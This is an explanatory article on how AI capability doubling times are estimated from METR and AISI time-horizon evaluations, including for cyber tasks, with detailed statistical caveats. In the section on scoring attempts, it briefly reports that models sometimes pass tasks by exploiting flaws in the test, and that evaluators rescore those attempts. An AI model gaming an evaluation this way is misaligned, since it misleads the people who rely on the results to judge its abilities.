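# Doubling times of AI capability: how they are fitted from evaluation results, and how far they can guide plans for cyber risk

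## What a capability doubling time measures

A capability doubling time is how long it takes for the length of the tasks that the best AI models can complete to double, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Evaluators estimate it by giving successive models the same tasks, converting each model's results into a task length, and fitting a curve to those lengths by release date. They did this first for software engineering and later for cybersecurity, using tasks in which a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and exploit it.

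The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute tracks the rate of cyber progress to help inform how governments prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses. Security plans often run for several years, and a doubling time appeals to planners because it seems to give them a single number for how much stronger AI tools for attack will be by the end of a plan. Whether a doubling time can do that depends first on what quantity has doubled.

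### Why a percentage score has no doubling time

Most tests of AI models are scored as the percentage of tasks the model gets right. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and an average of 50% by the time of the report. The score rose almost fivefold, but this does not show that models became almost five times as capable.

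When a model's test score doubles, its capability may or may not have doubled. A percentage has a ceiling, so a score of 50% can double only once, however much the models improve. The ratio between two scores also depends on which tasks the test contains. If an older model passes 10 of 100 tasks and a newer model passes 50, the newer model's score is five times as high. Adding 100 very easy tasks that both models pass raises the scores to 55% and 75%. The newer model's score is then less than one and a half times as high, although neither model has changed.

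Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the speed of progress need an interval scale, on which each extra unit stands for the same amount, as each extra degree Celsius stands for the same amount of extra heat. Scores on a benchmark (a standard test) are closer to a ranking. They can give good reason to think that one model is better than another, but Lewis argues that they cannot show how many times better it is.

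In practice, percentage scores are also hard to compare over time. Models improve until they pass nearly every task in a test, which evaluators call saturation, and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Researchers then build a harder test, but its percentages have no fixed relation to the old ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave this as a main reason for seeking a new measure. They said no single benchmark allowed a meaningful comparison between GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent paragraph, and the reasoning models of late 2024.

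### Human time as a scale

Evaluators describe each task by its human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete it, either timed or estimated by an expert. Unlike a percentage score, human time has no maximum, and a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task whatever other tasks are in the test. Hours also mean the same thing on easy and hard tests, so evaluators can place weak and strong models on a single axis, which is the advantage that *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* singles out.

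The examples below come from the tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, with their view of what work of each length amounts to.

| Human time | Example | What tasks of about this length represent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Choose which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a file of typed commands) | A piece of professional knowledge |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | A component of useful work |
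| 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation | The easiest meaningful step in a real software project |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples | The smallest job worth paying for on its own |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a financial testing tool to run on graphics chips, aiming to make it 30 times faster | A valuable software project |

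How long a task takes depends on who does it, so a scale based on human time shifts with the choice of people timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people hired to set the times were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. (METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is the nonprofit where Kwa and colleagues developed the method.) They started each task without prior context. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

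A subtler weakness is that equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than advancing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Human time gives doubling a clear meaning for task length, but it does not give Lewis the scale of ability that *General capability* requires, and a steady doubling of task length could hide uneven improvement in the models.

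### Time horizon and reliability

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. Evaluators fit a statistical curve to this decline and use it to estimate a time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a human takes, at which they predict the model will succeed at a stated rate. This rate, called the reliability level, is usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% were roughly five times shorter than horizons at 50%, so a horizon quoted without its reliability level is hard to interpret.

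AISI estimates that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. This estimate is for tasks that resemble those in AISI's test, with the model allowed at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of words in which models read and write.

METR describes a time horizon as a measure of how difficult a task is. The most common mistake is to read it as a running time, as if a two-hour horizon meant that a model could work unattended for two hours. METR notes that AI agents (models equipped with tools and left to act in many steps) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they take fewer actions, often write a program in one go, and have less to look up. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person two hours in a fraction of that time,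 or it might run for much longer and still fail.

Mistaking the time horizon for a running time matters in security, because someone might suppose that an attack that takes an expert two hours would give defenders two hours to notice it. Someone might also wrongly infer a long time horizon from a long running time. METR counts solving a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share the problems out. By the same reasoning, a model that tries one simple break-in against a thousand companies may run for days without having a long time horizon, though it could still do a lot of damage.

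A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can have a success rate far from 50% on any particular two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A planner therefore learns less from the horizon than the percentage suggests about whether a model can carry out a particular attack.

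A time horizon applies to a particular kind of work. A later METR note on the limitations of the 2025 paper, written by one of its main authors, reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. One model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. AI therefore has no single time horizon, and a figure for software does not automatically carry over to hacking.

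### From a series of models to a doubling time

Each horizon describes one model, so to measure progress, evaluators need an evaluation series, which is the results of successive models on one task set under comparable conditions. From the series they select the frontier models, those that were among the most capable at release. They then fit a curve to these models' horizons against release date. If the curve is exponential, the fitted horizon always takes the same amount of time to double, and this is the doubling time.

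Kwa and colleagues published the first such series in March 2025, covering 170 tasks and 13 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the pace might have quickened in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger task set and again found a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update's headline figures are a horizon of about a working week for recent models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

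AISI has applied METR's method to cyber tasks. It estimated in November 2025 that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, working with ten professional security experts, also applied the method to offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

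Doubling times are awkward to compare by eye, because a small difference in months can be a large difference in growth. Let D be the doubling time in months and H(0) the time horizon at some starting date. After t months the horizon is

H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/D).

With a doubling time of D months, the yearly growth factor is 2^(12/D). A doubling time of 8 months gives 12/8 = 1.5 doublings a year, for a growth factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The table applies this formula to several of the published figures and extends each over three years, purely as arithmetic.

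| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.6 | 5.9 times | about 200 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 times | about 1,000 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. A doubling time of 8 months gives a factor of 2.8, and one of 4 months gives a factor of 8. Over three years, the top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of more than 40. A three-year projection is therefore of little use to a planner who is unsure whether the doubling time is 8 months or 3.6.

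The formula can also be used to calculate the doubling time from observed growth. If horizons grow by a factor r in m months, the doubling time is m divided by the base-2 logarithm of r. According to METR's note on limitations, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the 2025 paper. The base-2 logarithm of 6 is about 2.6, so the doubling time over those months was about 3.5 months, half the long-run figure in the paper.

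On the fastest of these estimates, the length of tasks that models can complete grows tenfold in a year. The same note warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a model that needs human help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may then take more work to fix. The tests are even further from measuring damage from cyber attacks.

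### Three separate questions

Anyone planning with a doubling time has to ask how well evaluators know the past rate, whether that rate will continue, and what it would imply for cyber risk if it did. These questions are easy to confuse, and good evidence on one may help very little with the others.

How well we know the past rate depends on measurement and statistics. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from 8 months to 4.7 within three months, and each estimate relied on few models. More models and more long tasks would improve the estimates.

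Even a perfectly measured doubling time describes only models that already exist. It is a much weaker guide to future models, because developers may run into obstacles or find faster methods. AISI calls its own exponential curve an imperfect model that is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

AISI's cyber tasks are self-contained exercises that cover only some of the skills a real attack requires, and the institute does not claim to know how the results translate to defended systems. It also expects AI to strengthen defenders as well as attackers, and notes that capabilities developers now restrict may spread. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of the time horizon could leave a hospital or bank unsure how many more attacks to expect.

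## Estimating one model's time horizon

Every point on a time horizon chart is an estimate. Errors can enter when evaluators time people, score the model's attempts and fit the curve. METR has published its method and much of its data, so outside statisticians have redone the analysis to see how much the results change. AISI uses the same method to estimate its cyber horizons, so most of what follows applies to them too.

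### Timing people

For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used three collections of tasks. HCAST has 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench has a handful of research engineering problems, all rated at eight hours. The team also wrote 66 single-step tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, because HCAST's tasks were all too long to measure early models like GPT-2.

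People made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On HCAST, they worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the single-step tasks in a special web app, because the usual set-up added several seconds to each attempt, too much for a task that takes two seconds.

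A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours, compared with an ordinary mean of two and a half. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted the models' results better than the ordinary mean. The choice has a modest effect. Ordinary means would make the average times about 25% longer, according to METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the method.

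Leaving out failed attempts may matter more. If one expert finishes a task in three hours and two others give up after six, METR records three hours. Kwa and colleagues excluded failures because some people lacked the right expertise or got bored, and the pay scheme encouraged them to give up early and move on to easier tasks. But on the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so the recorded times may be too short. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people, they got a human time horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR was paying for up to eight hours' work per task. They regard this horizon as artificially low.

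METR has no usable timing for 29% of the tasks in its current set and relies on an expert's estimate instead, according to the reanalysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian. Most of the longest tasks are in this group. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, said that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions. He said this in a forum discussion of Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

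### Scoring repeated attempts

The model attempts each task six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's staff also look for attempts in which the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the test, and rescore them.

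When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead of using a pass mark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon rose from just under an hour to nearly two hours. They kept the pass mark because a model can average half marks on a task much more easily than it can match a human half the time.

Eight attempts at one task give much less information about a model's ability than one attempt at each of eight tasks, because a model can usually either do a task or not. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a given task all succeed or all fail 83% of the time. If attempts were independent, the fitted success rates would imply a figure of about 60%. The precision of a horizon therefore depends mainly on how many different tasks the set contains.

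### From success rates to a horizon

METR assumes that a model's success rate falls with task length along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and approaches zero for very long ones:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task and t is the task's human time. METR estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

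The formula is easier to interpret when rewritten in terms of odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

Suppose that h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. These values are close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any Anthropic model METR had measured by March 2026. Each doubling of task length then divides the odds of success by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The model has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task.

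The same equation gives the 80% horizon. At a success rate of 80% the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so (h/t)^β = 4. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/β).

With β = 0.6, the factor 4^(−1/0.6) is about 0.099, so a 50% horizon of 12 hours gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 11 minutes. If β were 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 3 hours. The slope therefore matters a great deal when judging what a model can do reliably.

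For any success rate p, the horizon is h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β). With the numbers above, the 99% horizon is about 20 seconds, but this figure means very little. METR estimated in its January note that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. METR also noted that the 50% and 80% horizons both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so they are not separate measurements. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

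METR estimates h and β by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Tasks come in families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n in the fit. A family of 16 tasks gets a total weight of 16 × 1/4 = 4, so it counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

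### The confidence interval

A model's estimated horizon depends on which tasks METR happened to write. METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap to estimate how much. If the set contains 80 task families, a program draws 80 at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks within each family and the attempts within each task in the same way, recalculates the weights, and fits a new curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

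The program starts by redrawing families because a model that succeeds at one task in a family tends to succeed at the others. Redrawing only the attempts would make the interval much too narrow, because it would leave out the luck involved in choosing the tasks.

These intervals are wide. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa wrote in the January note that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because the set has few tasks hard enough for such a model. If a redraw leaves out several of the tasks the model fails, little evidence remains of where its limit lies. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

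The original task set also had few tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models at the time. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counts only 14 and points out that passing one or two more would have lengthened a model's horizon considerably. The essay adds that most of these tasks were hacking exercises and machine learning problems, which AI companies already train their models to do. The bootstrap shows how much the horizon would vary with other tasks of the same kind, but not whether models do unusually well on that kind. It also assumes that the recorded human times are exact and that the logistic curve is the right shape.

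### How much the choice of analysis matters

In March 2026 METR published a note by Barry, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, that tests these assumptions on the current set of about 230 tasks from about 80 families. METR had just corrected a mistake in its code. The code included regularisation, a penalty used to keep a fit from following chance patterns too closely. The penalty favoured small values of β, which made all the curves slightly too flat.

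Flattening a curve pivots it around the middle of the range of task lengths. This lengthens the horizon of a strong model, whose success rate drops to 50% beyond that point, and shortens the horizon of a weak model, whose success rate drops to 50% before it. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The uncorrected figures had therefore somewhat exaggerated progress from earlier to recent models.

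#### Why a better record can lower the estimate

In the most surprising test, Barry changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task that takes people less than 15 minutes. The model occasionally fails such tasks, so the changed record is strictly better than its real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because the fit gives a lot of weight to failures that the curve makes very unlikely. On a steep curve with h = 12 hours and β = 1, the chance of failing a one-minute task is about 1 in 720, so even a few such failures are strong evidence against that curve. With β = 0.6 the chance is about 1 in 50, so the fitted curve ends up flatter. Results on very long tasks could show that this curve is too flat, but the set has no tasks longer than 30 hours. The curve therefore stays above 50% for too long, and the estimated horizon is too long as well.

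Without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper. The 50% horizon falls to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than 2 hours. Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because it was closest to the upper limit of the task set.

Barry also tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. One version assumed that a model has at least a 0.5% chance of failing any task. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, or made no assumption about the curve's exact shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Barry compared the methods' accuracy by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the rest. The most accurate version used a single slope for all models, which suggests that estimating a separate β for each model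 adds more noise than information.

#### Public and private tasks

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. For most models, leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% in either direction, but for Opus 4.6 it lowers the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of this drop comes from RE-Bench, whose tasks are all public. On four of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had success rates between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had rates between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems in general, and most RE-Bench tasks are of that kind. Barry therefore suspects that the high scores are genuine and that the drop shows how much a few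 tasks can affect a horizon. Even so, someone who had decided in advance to use only private tasks would have published a horizon of about seven hours instead of twelve.

#### Noise in the human times

Barry is least certain about the effect of errors in the human times. Barry compared several people's times on the same task and estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. The factor is about four for the experts' estimates, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily have a true length of three hours, or twenty.

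Random errors of this kind do not cancel out at the top of the range. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are there partly because their times were overestimated. When a strong model passes one of these, it gets credit for a longer task than it completed, which tends to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The errors also weaken the measured relationship between task length and success, which flattens the curves and lowers 80% horizons in general.

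As a simple check, Barry capped all human completion times at eight hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so badly overestimated human times on long tasks cannot fully explain their high scores.

Barry then tried SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). Because the errors in the human times can't be removed, this method adds random noise to them and measures its effect. Barry created 200 data sets at each of several levels of added noise, recalculated the horizons, and fitted a curve showing how they grew as the noise increased. Extending that curve backwards gives an estimate of the horizon with no errors in the human times. For Opus 4.6 the estimate was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original figure. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon.

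The correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the estimate for Opus 4.6 rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%, so Barry concluded that the true correction could be anywhere from zero to a 60% reduction. The method also relies on the errors following a log-normal distribution, in which very large errors are rare. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student who analysed METR's raw timings, found that extreme values are more common than they would be under this distribution.

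The table gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 under several of Barry's analyses.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to passes | About 9 hours |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

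Barry found that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the horizon within METR's confidence interval, and thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of method. However, these changes mostly lower the 50% horizons of recent models, so the published 12 hours is near the top of the range that a reasonable analyst might have reported.

#### The dispute over 80% horizons

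Analysts disagree even more about 80% horizons, which matters for cyber risk because AISI reports its cyber horizons at that level. Moss argued in February 2026 that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower a model's average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss calculated 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes for tasks chosen at random.

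Kwa and Barry replied that METR's method already takes much of this variation into account, because it fits each curve to all the tasks at once, easy and hard. Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong. Barry's alternative analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. Barry tentatively explains the disagreement by saying that Moss treated the experts' time estimates as exact, so errors in those estimates looked like real differences in difficulty. If that is right, more accurate timings would settle much of the argument. Until then, the 80% horizon is a rough figure even for a model that METR has tested thoroughly.

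### Does difficulty rise steadily with human time?

METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis. In their first version, the odds of success depend on human time through a function f that the data determine:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log t).

Each system has its own ability, α, while β and f are the same for all. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to METR's method with a single shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve made by joining shorter ones, and required that it never fall. Barry had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one to each model and saw no improvement in the predictions. A shared spline can draw on the results of all 26 systems.

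Their second version uses item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Each task has its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long it takes humans and partly on its task family and features specific to that task. This version also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way.

The fitted function is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. To check that this pattern was not due to chance, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results for task families they had left out of the fit. Both versions did better than the straight-line method on all twelve accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. For some of these systems, the new horizon fell outside METR's original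 95% interval. The methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest systems, so this finding gives no reason to revise the latest horizons.

Each doubling of the time horizon need not represent an equal gain in capability. A system with a 15-minute horizon is almost two doublings ahead of one with a 4-minute horizon, but it is only slightly more likely to succeed at a task of any given length.

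Nguyen and Fithian also compared their ability scores, α, with METR's published horizons. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. They suggest that METR's method may be measuring ability and expressing it in minutes. If so, METR's chart could be a good guide to how quickly ability has grown even where the horizons are wrong.

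The longest tasks take 30 hours, so nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond that length. If difficulty levels off again, a small improvement in a model could double its horizon several times. If it rises more steeply, horizons could grow slowly even while models improve as fast as before.

### Which errors affect the trend

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. Suppose the best model's horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in 21 months. That is three doublings, or one every 7 months. If both figures are twice as high as they should be, the true rise is from half an hour to 4 hours, which is still three doublings. But if only the later figure is wrong, and the true value is 40% lower at 4.8 hours, the horizon doubled only about 2.3 times, and the doubling time is more than 9 months.

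Many of the errors in a horizon have little effect on the trend, because they shift all models' horizons in similar ways. Faster experts would shorten the human times, and using arithmetic means would lengthen them, but by roughly similar proportions for easy and hard tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. They also found that random noise in the human times hardly changed the long-run trend, since the tasks range from seconds to many hours and an error of a factor of three is small by comparison.

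Other errors mainly affect the newest models, whose horizons are close to the upper limit of the task set. These include the regularisation mistake, the flattening caused by failures on easy tasks, and overestimated times for long tasks. All three make the latest horizons too long, so recent progress looks faster than it was. The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found affects models in the middle of the series instead, so it could change the shape of the trend around the time of GPT-4.

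Some errors could understate recent progress. Leaving out people's failed attempts probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, which would lower the newest models' horizons. Most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so METR relies on experts' estimates. Its January note reports a warning from METR researcher Tom Cunningham that a consistent error in those estimates, in either direction, could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

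## Fitting a doubling time to a few models

The last step, fitting a trend to the models' horizons, is simple enough to do by hand. But the fit often uses fewer than twenty models, so one or two of them can noticeably change the estimated doubling time.

### The straight line

If horizons grow exponentially, their logarithms rise in a straight line. Base-2 logarithms are convenient here, because a horizon doubles each time its base-2 logarithm goes up by 1. The line is

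log₂ H = a + b x,

where H is a model's horizon and x is its release date in months. The slope b is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is D = 1/b. A slope of 0.25 means a quarter of a doubling each month, or one doubling every four months.

Kwa and colleagues fit the line by ordinary least squares, which chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. For x they use the date the developer first publicly announced the model. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the method does not build exponential growth into the results.

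*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) notes that this second step treats the estimated horizons as exact. A model whose horizon is uncertain by a factor of four counts as much as one uncertain by a factor of two. Kwa and colleagues tried weighting the models unequally and found that the trend hardly changed.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of AI performance on labour-market tasks, also shows that both steps can be done at once, by fitting one success curve to all frontier models and letting it shift steadily with release date. The study cautions that any doubling time depends on how steep the success curve is, as well as on how much the models improve. Suppose horizons double every five months, which means they grow 5.3 times in a year. With the slope of β = 0.6 used earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate on a task of fixed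 length would rise from 50% to 73% over that year. With a much flatter curve, β = 0.15, it would rise only to 56%. The doubling time is the same in both cases, but the practical gain is much smaller with the flatter curve. For this reason, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* treats the change in success rates as the better measure of speed.

### Which models enter the fit

Planners usually want to know what the best available models can do, so evaluators fit the line to frontier models only. Ge and colleagues used METR data on 28 models, 15 of which METR had labelled as state of the art.

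Papers define the frontier differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability scale, counts models that set a new record at release. It estimates a rate of progress that corresponds to a horizon doubling time of about five months. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* instead uses the best models of each period. If progress stalled for a year, that year's best model would still enter a period-by-period fit and pull the line down, while a records-only fit would have a gap in its data.

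Record-holders are somewhat more likely than other models to have had lucky measurements, because they are selected by their measured horizons. If twenty equally capable models were tested one after another, and their measured horizons differed only by luck, three or four of them would set a new record on average. A chart of the records would then rise even though nothing had improved. Real horizons have grown far too much for luck to explain, but luck can still affect the fitted slope. The slope stays the same if all the record-holders are equally lucky, but if the number of competing models grows over time, later records will tend to be luckier and the slope will be too steep. Choosing only record-holders also removes the models that fell short, so the remaining points lie closer to the line than they otherwise would.

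The measured frontier also depends on which models evaluators have had time to test. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 the chart had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If the chart omits a model that would have set a new record, the frontier appears to reach that level later than it did.

### A worked example

The series below is invented. It has six models, released three months apart.

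| Month | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon | Value on fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.99 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 2.71 | +0.19 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 3.1 | 3.44 | −0.34 |
| 9 | 21 | 4.4 | 4.16 | +0.24 |
| 12 | 24 | 4.6 | 4.89 | −0.29 |
| 15 | 56 | 5.8 | 5.61 | +0.19 |

Write y for the base-2 logarithm of the horizon. The average month is x̄ = 7.5 and the average of y is ȳ = 3.8. The least-squares slope is

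b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)².

For the first model, x − x̄ is −7.5 and y − ȳ is −1.8, so their product is 13.5. The products for all six models add up to 38.1, and the squares of x − x̄ add up to 157.5. The slope is therefore 38.1/157.5 = 0.242 doublings per month, and the doubling time is 1/0.242, or 4.1 months. The intercept is a = 3.8 − 0.242 × 7.5 = 1.99. The slope and intercept give the fitted values in the table.

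The uncertainty comes from the last column. The squared differences add up to 0.323. Dividing by the degrees of freedom, which is the number of models minus the two quantities estimated (a and b), gives 0.323/4 = 0.081. The square root, s = 0.284, is the typical scatter around the line. Since 2^0.284 is about 1.22, a typical model's horizon is about 22% off the trend. The standard error of the slope is

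SE(b) = s / √Σ(x − x̄)² = 0.284/12.55 = 0.0227.

For a 95% interval with four degrees of freedom, we multiply the standard error by 2.776, from the t-distribution. This multiplier is larger than the 1.96 that would apply with a very large number of models, because six points give only a rough idea of the scatter. The margin is 0.063, so the interval for b runs from 0.179 to 0.305 doublings per month.

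Inverting these limits gives an interval for the doubling time D of 3.3 months (1/0.305) to 5.6 months (1/0.179). The interval for b is symmetrical, but the interval for D extends 0.9 months below the estimate and 1.5 months above it. D is the reciprocal of b, so a given change in b alters D more when growth is slower. If the scatter in this series were four times as large, the lower limit for b would fall below zero. The interval for D would then have no upper end, and the data would be consistent with no growth.

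The 95% means that if the assumptions hold and someone repeated the exercise many times with fresh scatter, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true doubling time. The interval is for the average rate over these 15 months. A range for the next model's horizon would have to be wider.

Even this tidy series leaves the growth rate uncertain. Horizons would grow about 4.4 times in a year with a doubling time of 5.6 months, and more than 12 times with one of 3.3 months.

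### What narrows the interval

Less scatter lowers the standard error by reducing s. More models, or models spread over a longer period, lower it by increasing the sum under the square root. The table changes one of these factors at a time, keeping the slope at 0.242 and the models evenly spaced.

| Series | Standard error of b | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 models over 15 months | 0.0254 | 2.8 to 7.5 months |
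| 6 models over 15 months (the example) | 0.0227 | 3.3 to 5.6 months |
| 12 models over 15 months | 0.0174 | 3.6 to 4.9 months |
| 6 models over 30 months | 0.0113 | 3.7 to 4.8 months |
| 6 models over 15 months, half the scatter | 0.0113 | 3.7 to 4.8 months |

Doubling the length of the window narrows the confidence interval for the doubling time more than doubling the number of models does. Going from six models to four makes the interval much wider, mainly because the multiplier from the t-distribution rises from 2.8 to 4.3. With three models, the interval would have no upper limit.

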